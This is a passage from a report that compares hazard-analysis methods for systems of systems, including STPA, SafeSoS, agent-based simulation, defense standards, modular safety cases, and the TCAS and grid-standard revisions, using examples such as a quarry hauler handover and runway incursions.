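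The criticism is still partly right, because STPA does not require the analyst to go through the combinations of unsafe actions. Fifteen unsafe actions make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and a team will probably examine only those that someone thinks of. Oscarsson and colleagues describe their search for causes as brainstorming that stopped when nobody could suggest any more. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) acknowledged that people had until then applied STPA ad hoc, and proposed a formal structure for it and ways to automate parts of the analysis.

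The hazards an analyst finds depend heavily on the context they imagine. For example, Baumgart and Punnekkat concluded that a delayed request for control might frustrate the operator but would not be hazardous. But the delay could be fatal if the operator wants control because someone is standing in front of the hauler and the control room has not noticed. The operator's emergency stop will not work until the remote control connects.

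STPA's developers view its range much more favorably. Leveson and Thomas published their handbook before Baumgart and Punnekkat's guidance, but it addresses part of the criticism. They say STPA can handle very complex systems because the analyst works from the top down. A first diagram might show two or three pilots as a single flight crew, and the analyst adds detail only where it matters. They also say that engineers can use STPA early in development to find problems that they previously found only in operation.

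There is some precedent for using the approach on large systems of systems. The references in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) include a 2006 conference paper on a system-theoretic hazard analysis of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which Redmond modeled a year later. But that program had a central manager. Working from the top down makes a large system easier to handle, but it doesn't reveal to one owner the assumptions built into another owner's software.

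Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure usually leaves out physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. Redmond's proximity hazards therefore need a separate search.

### SafeSoS

Before analysts can look for hazards between constituents, they need to know what the constituents are and how they behave. In *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat propose SafeSoS, a process for collecting this information at three levels.

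The macro level covers the whole site and its surroundings. Analysts list the constituents, the weather, other vehicles that could enter, and the people who might be at risk, including visitors and rescue teams who know nothing about the machines. They also describe typical situations, such as starting up in the morning or recovering from an emergency stop.

The meso level covers the messages between constituents and how their states depend on one another. The micro level covers what happens inside a single constituent, but only where it affects the whole, such as how a hauler carries out a remote emergency stop.

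Analysts then apply HAZOP guide words at each level. At the macro level, "late" might mean the site operator learns too late that an unauthorized person has entered. At the meso level, it might mean data on a hauler's position arrives late. "More" can mean more machines are working than at the start of the day, so the guide words cover some changes in the system's membership.

Baumgart and colleagues compared two designs for the handover. The remote control sends its request for a hauler to the server in one design and to the hauler itself in the other. They drew the messages as diagrams, and a short program turned these into a table for engineers to fill in with possible failures and their effects. One failure was the wrong hauler responding to the remote control. The engineers rated its severity 9 out of 10 where people might be working, but 6 at the charging station, where it would damage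 equipment and stop production. Both designs could leave a hauler connected to neither controller, possibly with no working emergency stop.

SafeSoS records the states that Baumgart and Punnekkat say are missing from STPA. But like CompHAT, it relies on independent owners to share details of their systems. Baumgart and colleagues report that their analysis identified many risks that might otherwise have been overlooked, including some in the handover to remote control. They do not report the number of risks or a comparison with another method.

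### Truck platoons

In a platoon, several trucks drive close together under the control of the one in front, which saves fuel and road space. The trucks can have different makers and owners, and can join or leave during a journey. In *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to Perform Hazard Analysis* (2023), Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg studied platooning with a standard language for modeling large systems and organizations. Instead of STPA, they used tables that follow the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. Under this standard, engineers combine possible failures with driving situations and set a safety goal for each hazard.

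The core of their model is a state machine, a diagram of the states a truck can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Every truck has the same state machine, because a truck that is following may later lead. Describing roles handles changes in membership better than diagramming particular trucks would. Kihlström and colleagues also think a state machine is easier to keep consistent than a separate message diagram for each scenario.

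Kihlström and colleagues go through the model one part at a time and list nine hazards, one of which arises on hills. A truck that can sustain 25 meters a second climbs a 200-meter slope in 8 seconds. In that time, a weaker truck behind it that can sustain only 20 meters a second covers 160 meters. This opens a 40-meter gap, and an outside vehicle can pull into it. Both trucks work perfectly, so analyzing each truck separately could easily miss the hazard. The corresponding safety goal is that the lead truck must be able to close the gap, split the platoon or dissolve it.

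Another hazard is that a truck joins with incorrect data about its weight or brakes, so the leader sets an unsafe distance. The safety goal for this hazard relies on inspections to ensure that trucks supply correct data. Kihlström and colleagues also consider detailed standards for platoon control essential. Relying on inspections and standards is reasonable for public roads, where governments can inspect trucks and ban those that do not comply, but it means that an outside authority solves much of the problem of divided control before the analysis begins. The paper does not test whether the model reveals more hazards than an ordinary analysis would.

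### Comparisons with fault trees and failure analysis

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while using much less time and far fewer resources. They refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops for details.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), from the University of Stuttgart, gives a detailed comparison of STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students, most of them in master's programs, into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, using a different one of the three methods for each system. Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the method. They then had two hours to list software safety requirements, meaning things the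 software must or must not do.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each method's share of the total requirements from all three methods. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, and counted how many types each method covered.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
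| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more than FMEA or fault trees but took significantly longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems the most thorough, while the two older methods seem more efficient.

They measure efficiency only by time. In the share of requirements found per minute, STPA did about 10 percent better than FMEA and 45 percent better than fault trees. The groups using STPA also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners, but not the claim that the time is well spent. Other evidence on speed is mixed. Oscarsson and colleagues cite a study of a four-wheel-drive powertrain in which STPA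 was much faster than the alternatives.

The results on thoroughness are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Each group submitted one joint list per task, so the comparison appears to rest on only three lists for each method. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, so they show how the students' requirements were divided among the methods. They cannot show how many requirements all three methods missed. A method also scores higher for a longer list, even if some of the additional requirements are unnecessary.

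STPA's developers compared it with the standard safety process for civil aircraft, using a wheel brake system. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. This result supports STPA, although its developers probably apply it better than most users would. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists a more recent study that compares HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM and STPA on automatic emergency brakes.

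Brakes and train doors are poor tests of divided control, because one manufacturer can usually see the whole design. TCAS involves two aircraft, often with different owners, but the students in Stuttgart received its design documents before they began. A quarry company would seldom have such documents for its contractor's remote control.

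## Searching for hazards by simulation

A HAZOP or STPA can record only the dangerous sequences that somebody has thought of. Redmond's program joined links into chains that nobody had seen whole, but people had written each link. In agent-based simulation, engineers instead write rules for how each constituent behaves, run many simulated constituents together in the same world and observe what their interaction produces.

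*Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on what the other units can do, the procedures in force, whether the crews expect an enemy or a ceasefire, and when the mistake occurs in relation to other patrols. A HAZOP team would easily think of the mistaken report, but it would struggle to work out its effects in every state the rest of the force might be in.

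The effects of a small change can be just as hard to follow. In a paper from the same workshop, Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling mention a fairly simple computer service that could break down completely because its database became slightly slower, a change few analysts would list as a serious fault.

### The York method

*System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) tests the idea on a military system of systems. Alexander developed the idea in his 2007 doctoral thesis at the University of York, and he and Kelly published a later version, SimHAZAN, in 2013.

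The engineers start from an existing description of the architecture, for example one in the UK Ministry of Defence's standard notation. They choose the accidents to watch for, such as collisions between aircraft, and the missions to simulate. Then they program each constituent system as an agent that takes in information, sets goals and picks plans to reach them.

Next, the engineers list deviations from normal behavior, such as the loss of a radio. Some come from concerns they already have. To find others, they apply five guide words to each of six parts of a generic agent, which gives 30 prompts.

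The computer then runs the model with different combinations of deviations and logs what every agent does. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since 20 deviations that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. The York team therefore gives each deviation a probability and runs only the combinations whose probability is above a cutoff of 1 in 10 million per year of operation, a figure taken from the nuclear industry. Suppose three deviations are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a year. Any two of them together have a chance of 1 in a million, so the computer runs each pair, but it skips the combination of all three, which has a chance of 1 in a billion.

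Like Redmond's stopping rule, this cutoff does not limit the combined probability of everything the computer skips. Fifty deviations can form 230,300 groups of four, and if each group fell just below the cutoff, their combined probability could reach 2.3 percent a year. The computer may also skip a fairly likely pair of deviations if they share a cause, such as a power failure that silences two radios.

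### From accident logs to rules

A large set of runs produces far more data than anyone can read, so the York team uses a decision-tree program, a simple form of machine learning, to find which deviations are associated with which accidents.

Suppose engineers simulate all eight combinations of three deviations: aircraft 1 loses its radio, aircraft 2 takes off late, and a radar reports old positions. Only the two runs with both a lost radio and a late takeoff end in a collision. The program looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the runs with collisions from the others. It might begin with the radio, because none of the four runs with a working radio end in a collision, while two of the four with a lost radio do. Splitting the lost-radio runs by takeoff time then completes the separation. The resulting rule is that a lost radio and a late takeoff together lead to a collision,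 whether or not the radar reports old positions.

The rule does not explain how the collision came about, so the team uses a tracing tool by Lam and Barber. The tool works backward through the log of a single run, using a stored list of which kinds of event can cause which others. It might trace an air strike to a drone's plan, the plan to a goal of destroying an enemy unit, and the goal to a report of where that unit was. Engineers then judge whether the same thing could happen in reality and, if so, change the equipment, the way the constituents connect or the operating rules.

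The method works with almost any kind of agent, including one controlled by a neural network, because it needs only the agent's observed behavior. It also systematically examines combinations of deviations, which STPA does not require.

There is little evidence that the method finds important hazards. The 2008 paper reports that two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry, produced "some interesting hazards", but it doesn't list them or give the number of runs. It calls for a trial in a real development project. It argues that the method is useful if it finds even one hazard that other methods missed. That is a low standard, because an engineer could spend the months it takes to build a model on a HAZOP instead. The paper acknowledges that the effort of investigating unrealistic hazards could make the method impractical.

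It also warns that a detailed model with an attractive animation may lead engineers to believe a system is safe because they have seen no accidents. They may also stop looking for other causes once the tracing tool gives them a neat explanation.

A later York project on air traffic, ASHiCS, studied the use of search algorithms to find hazards in simulations automatically. Such an algorithm typically scores each run by how close it came to an accident, makes small changes to the most dangerous runs and simulates them again. It can find rare accidents in far fewer runs than testing a fixed list of combinations. But the share of its runs that end in an accident doesn't measure how likely an accident is, because the search is designed to favor dangerous runs.

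### Hazards in air traffic

Air traffic researchers have used agent-based models mainly to estimate risk. In the TOPAZ method of the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), pilots and other experts first brainstorm hazards. Analysts then build as many of these hazards as practical into a model of the aircraft, equipment, pilots and controllers, and run the model many times with random variations, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.

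*Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis* (Blom, Stroeve and Bosse, 2013) examined how many known hazards agent-based models can represent. NLR had collected more than 4,000 hazards from its safety studies since 1995. Researchers removed duplicates and study-specific details, which left 525. These include a transponder that sends the wrong call sign, a pilot who confirms something without checking it, and two control centers with different versions of an aircraft's planned route.

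Blom and colleagues took a random half of the 525 hazards and matched each to one or more "model constructs", reusable pieces of a model such as a rule for how a controller divides attention between tasks. They began with 13 constructs from TOPAZ, added 11 from a university research group in Amsterdam, and devised 14 more for the remaining hazards.

| Constructs available | Hazards modeled well | Modeled partly | Not modeled |
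|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 24 | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 38 | 92% | 6% | Less than 3% |

The most widely used construct, multi-agent situation awareness, helped to represent 41 percent of the hazards, though not always by itself. Blom and colleagues used the constructs 523 times for about 260 hazards, or roughly two per hazard. Multi-agent situation awareness keeps a separate record of what each person or machine believes about the others, so an error can pass from one to the next. This suits accidents like Überlingen, where the controller wrongly believed that the conflict was over.

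The total of more than 97 percent is weak evidence that the constructs would cover other hazards, because Blom and colleagues devised the last 14 to fit hazards in this same half of the database. Ten of those 14 are each used for only one hazard, and adding enough constructs in this way would eventually bring the total to 100 percent. The fair test is the other half of the database, which they set aside for later validation.

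They also ran no simulations to get these figures. Instead, a team of analysts reasoned about whether the constructs could reproduce each hazard, which they call "mental simulation". Stroeve and Everdij (2018) defend this kind of qualitative work with agent-based models as useful in its own right in *Agent based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport*, and it takes less work than programming every hazard. But the figures show only that analysts can describe most known hazards in the language of these models, not that a simulation would have found the hazards without brainstorming first.

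### Two ways to estimate the risk of a runway collision

A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. In *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, Blom, Stroeve and de Jong model a runway that taxiing aircraft sometimes cross while others take off. An alert system warns the controller when an incursion is about to happen.

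Analysts conventionally estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with the incursion and branches at each safeguard: whether the crew sees the other aircraft, whether the controller does, and whether the alert works. They give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along the path to a collision. In an agent-based model, the crews, the controller and the alert system instead act in simulated time, and the analyst counts the collisions.

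The two can give different answers because safeguards often fail together. Suppose the crew and the controller each miss the other aircraft half the time in fog but only 1 percent of the time in clear weather, and fog is present 10 percent of the time. Each then misses it 5.9 percent of the time overall. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.35 percent chance that both miss it. The true chance is 2.5 percent, about seven times as high, because most of the double misses happen in fog.

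Timing has a similar effect. Suppose the alert sounds 15 seconds before a collision, the controller takes 5 seconds to react and 3 to speak, and the crew needs 6 to stop. The crew then stops with one second to spare. If the controller is finishing another call and takes 7 seconds to react, the aircraft collide, although the alert worked and everyone responded. An event tree can include branches for fog and late warnings, but an analyst has to think of them and supply their probabilities, whereas the simulation calculates those probabilities from the weather and reaction times.

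*Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) applied both methods to the same scenario. According to Blom and colleagues, the comparison showed "considerable differences" in the estimated risk and many advantages for the agent-based model, whose only disadvantage was the expertise it requires. These are the judgments of the people who developed the agent-based method. The difference between the two estimates also does not show which is more accurate, and runway collisions are too rare to check either estimate against. Checking both methods against something frequent enough to count, such as how often crews stop in time after an alert, would be more convincing.

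NLR also applied its models to past incursions. *A risk-based framework for assessment of runway incursion events* (Stroeve, van Doorn and colleagues, 2015) points out that safety managers rate an incursion's severity mainly by how close the aircraft came. That distance depends a good deal on luck, since the same mistake can leave the aircraft 20 meters apart one day and a kilometer apart the next. *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (Stroeve, Som and colleagues, 2016) instead describes the situation at the start of an incursion, for example a lost crew in a small aircraft entering the runway as a large one lands in good visibility. It then uses simulation to estimate how often that situation would lead to a collision. Errors in the model matter less here, because safety managers mostly need to know which kinds of incursion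 are worse than others.

### How many runs are enough?

The hazards that concern safety engineers most are rare ones, because people soon notice a hazard that causes trouble every week. Rare events are expensive to simulate. Suppose each run of a model represents one runway crossing and has an unknown probability p of ending in a collision. The chance that N independent runs all end safely is

(1 − p)^N

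To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million runs without a collision. If p were 1 in a million, the chance of that many safe runs in a row would be less than 5 percent. For any small p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p. At one second per run, 3 million runs would take a single processor 35 days. An airport with 100,000 crossings a year would need 30 years to collect the same evidence from real traffic.

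Three million safe runs give only an upper limit on p. To estimate p with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, the engineer needs to see about 100 collisions. If p is 1 in a million, that means about 100 million runs, which would take the same processor more than three years.

Splitting methods reduce this number by dividing the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a collision requires two aircraft to pass through six distances, each smaller than the last, and that a pair that reaches one distance has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next. The last distance is the collision itself. The computer proceeds as follows:

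1. It runs the model 1,000 times. In about 100 runs, the aircraft reach the first distance, and the computer saves the full state of the simulation at that moment.
2. It starts 1,000 new runs from these saved states, with fresh random variations. About 100 reach the second distance.
3. It repeats this for the remaining distances and multiplies the six fractions together.

Multiplying six fractions of about one tenth gives a probability of about 1 in a million, estimated from 6,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 23 percent of the estimate. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 32,400 partial runs, about 3,000 times fewer runs than the direct method requires.

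The saving depends on choosing stages that lead to the accident. If most collisions follow a transponder failure that occurs in 1 flight in 10,000, the first 1,000 runs will probably include no such failure. The computer will keep copying close approaches between aircraft with working transponders, and its estimate will be much too low. One remedy is to simulate the failure separately. If a collision occurs in 1 run in 100 when the transponder has failed, a few thousand runs with the failure switched on are enough to estimate that rate, which the analyst then multiplies by 1 in 10,000. But the analyst has to know which failure to switch on, so this step again depends on foresight.

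NLR has used such techniques for air traffic and drones. The risk model in NLR (2021) represents drone flights over a city, with separate parts for the aircraft, its navigation, its collision-avoidance equipment and the remote pilot. It combines a splitting method with a division of the risk into separate conditions.

### What safe runs do not show

Three million safe runs show that collisions are rare in the simulation, but they may be more common at the airport if the simulation represents it poorly. Suppose the rate at which controllers overlook an aircraft is uncertain by a factor of three, and the risk of collision is proportional to that rate. The estimated risk is then also uncertain by a factor of three, and more runs would not reduce this uncertainty. If three such unknowns multiply together, the uncertainty can reach a factor of 27.

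In a separate step of TOPAZ, analysts estimate how each known difference between the model and the real operation could change the result. These differences include wrong parameter values, hazards left out of the model and misunderstandings of how the operation should work. This is good practice, but it covers only differences that somebody has noticed. Blom and colleagues also acknowledge that assessing a hazard outside the model can miss emergent behavior, which is why they wanted to include more hazards in the model.

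Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly separate two questions about completeness: whether the analysis reveals all the hazards in the model, and whether the model contains all the hazards of the real system. More computing power helps only with the first. A model of the Iberian grid that tracked power and frequency but not voltage could not produce the blackout of April 2025, however many times it ran. Likewise, a simulation of flight planning in which every waypoint had a unique name would not have reproduced the failure that shut down the NATS computers.

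A simulation is therefore much better at suggesting hazards than at ruling them out. If a lost radio and a late takeoff lead to a collision in the simulation, engineers can look up the procedure for lost radios, ask pilots what they would do, or try the situation in a flight simulator. A false alarm wastes some of their time. If the simulation produces no collision, they have no such sequence of events to check. They also cannot compare the results with a complete list of hazards because, as Rae and Alexander observe, no deterministic method exists for finding all of a system's hazards.

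Refining a model until it behaves as expected is the usual way to build confidence in it, but can make it worse at finding surprises. The procedure that Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling propose in their workshop paper begins with this kind of refinement, which makes sense for their test case, a herd of animals whose movements people have observed. But nobody knows the joint behavior of a new system of systems, so a modeler who removes every odd result as a bug may remove a real hazard. It seems safer to check each constituent's model against records of that constituent, and to change the joint behavior only if someone can point to the error in the code.

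Others try to use facts that the builders did not supply. A NASA proposal, *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*, would combine simulation with historical and operational data and repeat the search throughout the design of new airspace operations. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines parts of STPA with simulation to look for accidents that follow from wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings. The approach is still a proof of concept, with a car door lock as its example.

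Independent ownership makes the models harder to build, because a simulation needs each constituent's behavior in enough detail to run it. As a compromise, each owner can supply a sealed program that behaves like its system. In the quarry, connecting such a program from the contractor to a simulated server could have revealed the hauler that nobody controls. But this would have worked only if the program included the operator's new check of the area, and the contractor had no particular reason to think the delay mattered.

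## Keeping a hazard analysis current when owners change their systems

A sealed program from the contractor would represent its equipment accurately only until the equipment was next updated. Every method of hazard analysis has this problem, because its results apply to the constituents as they were when analysts examined them. An owner can invalidate those results by upgrading a constituent, withdrawing it or putting it to a new use.

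A new use of a system is easy to miss because the equipment doesn't change. The US Army designed the Patriot air defense system to move often and run for a few hours at a time. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second. The radar therefore searched the wrong place for an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

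A system with more owners also changes more often. Suppose eight owners each make two updates a year at unrelated times, or one update every 23 days on average. If an analysis takes two months, the chance of finishing it before anyone changes anything is about 7 percent. If only one update in five affects anyone else, the chance of finishing before such an update is about 59 percent. Finding out quickly which updates affect others therefore helps, but an owner often can't tell alone, as with the quarry contractor's 20-second check. Rerunning an automated interface search like Redmond's is quick, but the owner has to revise its model first.

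### US defense practice

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, replaced the edition that Redmond used and added a task called system-of-systems hazard analysis. In this task, a contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems are combined, and traces each one to the interfaces, data and stakeholders involved. The contractor then estimates the risk, recommends mitigations and checks that they work.

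This happens only if the government orders it. The standard's general requirements apply whenever a contract invokes the standard, but each task applies only if the contract specifically calls for it. The contract must also list the systems that make up the whole, so whoever writes it largely decides which interactions anyone will examine.

The task includes no instruction to update the analysis, although the preceding task in the standard, for individual systems, includes one. The general requirements partly fill this gap, since a program office must keep looking for hazards throughout a system's life and consider changes to its interfaces, users, software and missions. The standard also suggests that safety staff take part in configuration control, the formal process for approving design changes. This works for changes the office itself approves, but it does not require the surveillance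 aircraft's program office to tell the destroyer's office about an update.

Pentagon policy requires an official to accept the risk of a known hazard before anyone is exposed to it. A program manager can accept low and medium risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the acquisition chief of the service or agency accepts high ones. Each acceptance covers only a given configuration, use and environment, so a change to any of these can require a new acceptance.

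Redmond's chain from the Airborne Laser to the Aegis destroyer, rated catastrophic and remote, would be a serious risk in the standard's matrix. The task description does not specify whether the laser's or the destroyer's executive officer should accept that risk. Each office could reasonably regard it as the other's, because the laser would cause the error and the destroyer would fire the missile.

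The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) proposes a joint risk board led by a senior person from the organization that manages the system of systems. The board would set its own severity ratings, because a minor risk to one program can be a major risk to the whole. This would address the problem of the observer's team classing a wrong position report as poor performance. But the guide only encourages owners to send members, and acknowledges that they may not, since the system of systems is not their main concern.

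The guide also describes a change board for military satellite communications. Engineers from each program tell the board early about the changes they anticipate, and supply technical details only if a change seems to affect others. With such a board at the quarry, the contractor would have mentioned a new check before connecting, and the server's engineers could have asked how long it took. The arrangement works only if engineers trust that disclosing a plan will not give others a way to block it. It also takes time, and the Department of Defense notes that these engineers are already fully committed to their own systems.

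Even an agreed change can create a temporary hazard. If three systems need matching updates, their owners will probably release them on different dates, and the system of systems has to work safely in between. The guide suggests testing the first update against simulations of the ones not yet released.

Both documents are somewhat out of date. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it or adopt a non-government standard. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide for Systems* describes the 2008 guide as largely out of sync with current work in the field. In 2025 the university joined a project to update it.

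### Rules that every constituent follows

Owners can avoid repeating some of the analysis if they agree on rules that keep the whole system safe whatever happens inside each constituent. *Defining and Decomposing Safety Policy for Systems of Systems* (Hall-May and Kelly, 2005) calls such a set of rules a safety policy. The analyst starts from an objective and divides it into narrower goals until each is a rule that some constituent can follow. *Structuring Safety Policy Decomposition*, also by Hall-May and Kelly, records this breakdown in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that shows which lower goals support each higher one.

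The quarry's rule that a hauler stops by itself when no controller is connected follows from the objective that someone can always stop a moving hauler. An analyst derives such rules from what each constituent can do, how its actions affect the others and what the surroundings are like, and all of these can change. If the quarry company buys heavier haulers that need 60 meters to stop instead of 20, a person 40 meters away is no longer safe, even though every hauler still follows the rule. A policy usually stays valid longer than a detailed analysis, but someone still has to check the facts it is based on.

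Rules also get in the way of work. *Eliciting safety policy and balancing with operational fitness in systems of systems* (Despotou, Hall May and Kelly, 2006) addresses this problem. When a rule obstructs daily work, people tend to grant exemptions, like the one that let the Black Hawks enter the no-fly zone before the fighters' sweep. Each exemption changes what operators of the other constituent systems can safely assume, so they need to be told about it.

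### Modular safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* considers how to divide a safety case into parts and applies ideas from software architecture to the divided case. In a modular safety case for a system of systems, each owner writes a module stating the guarantees for their own system and their assumptions about the others. If an update leaves an owner's guarantees intact, the other owners can keep their modules unchanged.

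For the quarry, the modules might include these entries:

| Owner | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry company | The server releases a hauler only when the remote control requests it | The remote control connects within 1 second of the release |
| Contractor | The remote control connects within 1 second of the release | The server releases the hauler that the operator requested |

After the update, the contractor would have to change its guarantee to 20 seconds. Anyone who compared the new guarantee with the quarry company's assumption would see the conflict, even without access to either owner's software.

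People have difficulty writing down assumptions they don't know they are making. The remote control had always connected within a second, so the server's designers might never have thought to mention it. The designers of NATS's software would have had to realize they were assuming that each waypoint name identified only one place. Modules also save the most work for changes that their designers anticipated, because the designers can choose boundaries that contain those changes.

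A written guarantee may also be false. As Rushby warns in *Composing Safe Systems*, "Your stuff may be correct, but the other guy's might not be". He discusses partitioning, which allows only permitted flows of information between components, so that each keeps the properties it had before they were combined. Partitioning could stop a faulty program from corrupting another program's memory, but it would not stop the surveillance aircraft from sending the destroyer a wrong position, because that message uses a permitted channel.

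### The long revision of TCAS

TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, such as from "climb" to "descend", if the first advice is not working. TCAS Version 7 did this poorly when one crew maneuvered against the advice and both aircraft climbed or descended together at nearly the same height. Researchers working for Eurocontrol had identified the weakness and proposed a correction before the Überlingen collision. Eurocontrol later calculated that the corrected logic would have changed the Boeing's advice to "climb". If the Boeing's crew had followed that advice and the Tupolev had kept descending, the aircraft would not have collided.

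| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Around 2000 | European researchers report the weakness and propose a correction |
| January 2001 | Two airliners narrowly miss each other over Japan |
| July 2002 | Two aircraft collide over Überlingen |
| November 2003 | ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, tells pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller |
| June 2008 | RTCA, a US body that writes avionics standards, publishes the standard for version 7.1 |
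| December 2011 | The European Union makes version 7.1 compulsory |
| March 2012 | The EU requirement takes effect for new aircraft |
| December 2015 | The EU deadline for existing aircraft passes |
| January 2017 | ICAO's worldwide deadline passes |

The new rule for pilots took 17 months after the collision, while the EU's equipment deadline came more than 13 years after it. A rule needs new text and training, but new logic needs extensive testing, because a correction for one kind of encounter can make another kind worse, and version 7.1 had to work with aircraft that still had version 7. This testing may justify much of the six years it took to produce the standard, but the EU then took three and a half years to adopt a requirement and gave airlines four more to meet it.

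Studies for Eurocontrol estimated that a mid-air collision would occur over Europe about once every three years without version 7.1, and a quarter as often with it. The first figure was probably too high. No two airliners collided over Europe between the Überlingen collision and March 2012, and at the estimated rate there was only about a 4 percent chance of that. Even if the true rate was lower, the delay risked many lives.

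Airlines had a weak incentive to upgrade early because each paid the full cost for its own aircraft, while part of the benefit went to people on other airlines' aircraft. A requirement to upgrade solves this problem only where it applies, and the United States did not require its airlines to upgrade existing aircraft for domestic flights.

### Mandatory standards for the US grid

North American grid companies wrote their own reliability rules and followed them voluntarily until after the 2003 blackout. NERC and a federal task force had already called for mandatory rules in the late 1990s. In July 2005 Congress passed a law that covers every owner, operator and user of the main transmission grid. In 2006 the federal energy regulator, FERC, chose NERC to write and enforce the standards. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed. Those 83 became enforceable that June,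 with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

This took less than four years from the blackout, far less time than the TCAS revision. Much of the text already existed, one national government could impose it, and companies did not have to replace the same device across a worldwide fleet. The division of labor is also useful. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem but cannot write the standard, so the rules come from people who know the equipment.

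The standards cover several of the failures of 2003, including overgrown trees and poorly trained operators, but they less reliably make companies look for new interactions. In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led within minutes to a blackout that affected about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators had not adequately studied or monitored how neighboring networks affected their own. The operators were by then legally required to follow the standards, but they still lacked much of the information needed for a joint analysis.

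### Incident reports and run-time monitoring

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular channel for warning other airlines.

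The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for it, but NASA receives the reports and removes the names. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Both arrangements matter because people who report an incident are often admitting their own mistakes.

A report helps other operators only if they receive it in time and can tell from it what to do. Two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran, Israeli forces told the US Army that Patriot lost accuracy after running continuously for eight hours. The Army corrected the software within days and warned users about "very long" running times, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the missile struck.

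People also report only what seems wrong to them. The Black Hawk pilots who used the wrong identification code in the no-fly zone would not have reported it, because nobody had told them the code was wrong.

Run-time monitoring can catch some of these unnoticed departures. Software checks whether the assumptions behind the hazard analysis still hold, and raises an alarm or takes a safe action when one does not. In the quarry, the server could start a timer whenever it released a hauler and raise an alarm if the remote control had not connected after one second. This check would have detected the contractor's change at the first handover, even if the contractor had disclosed nothing. But somebody must first have recognized the one-second assumption, just as with a modular safety case.

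A monitor can introduce hazards too. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed without its operators noticing, so a monitor needs to signal regularly that it is still working. Its response also needs analysis, because stopping one constituent is safe only if the others can operate safely without it. The NATS shutdown, for example, protected controllers from corrupt data but stranded travelers.

### What owners can do without an authority

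An owner acting alone can do more with some of these remedies than with others.

| Remedy | What one owner can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Change board | Announce its own changes | Early notice of their changes |
| Safety policy | Make its own system stop safely | Compliance with shared rules |
| Modular safety case | List its assumptions | Truthful guarantees, kept up to date |
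| Incident reporting | Learn from its own incidents | Reports from other owners, and protection for those who make them |
| Run-time monitoring | Check what crosses its own interfaces | Data about the rest of the system |

The last column contains most of what catches a hazard between two systems, and some authority usually has to secure it. In the TCAS revision, engineers had a correction years before regulators required airlines to install it. Grid companies had written rules before 2003, but nobody could penalize a company for breaking them. A shared standard guides willing owners, but it does little about an owner that would bear the cost while others benefited.

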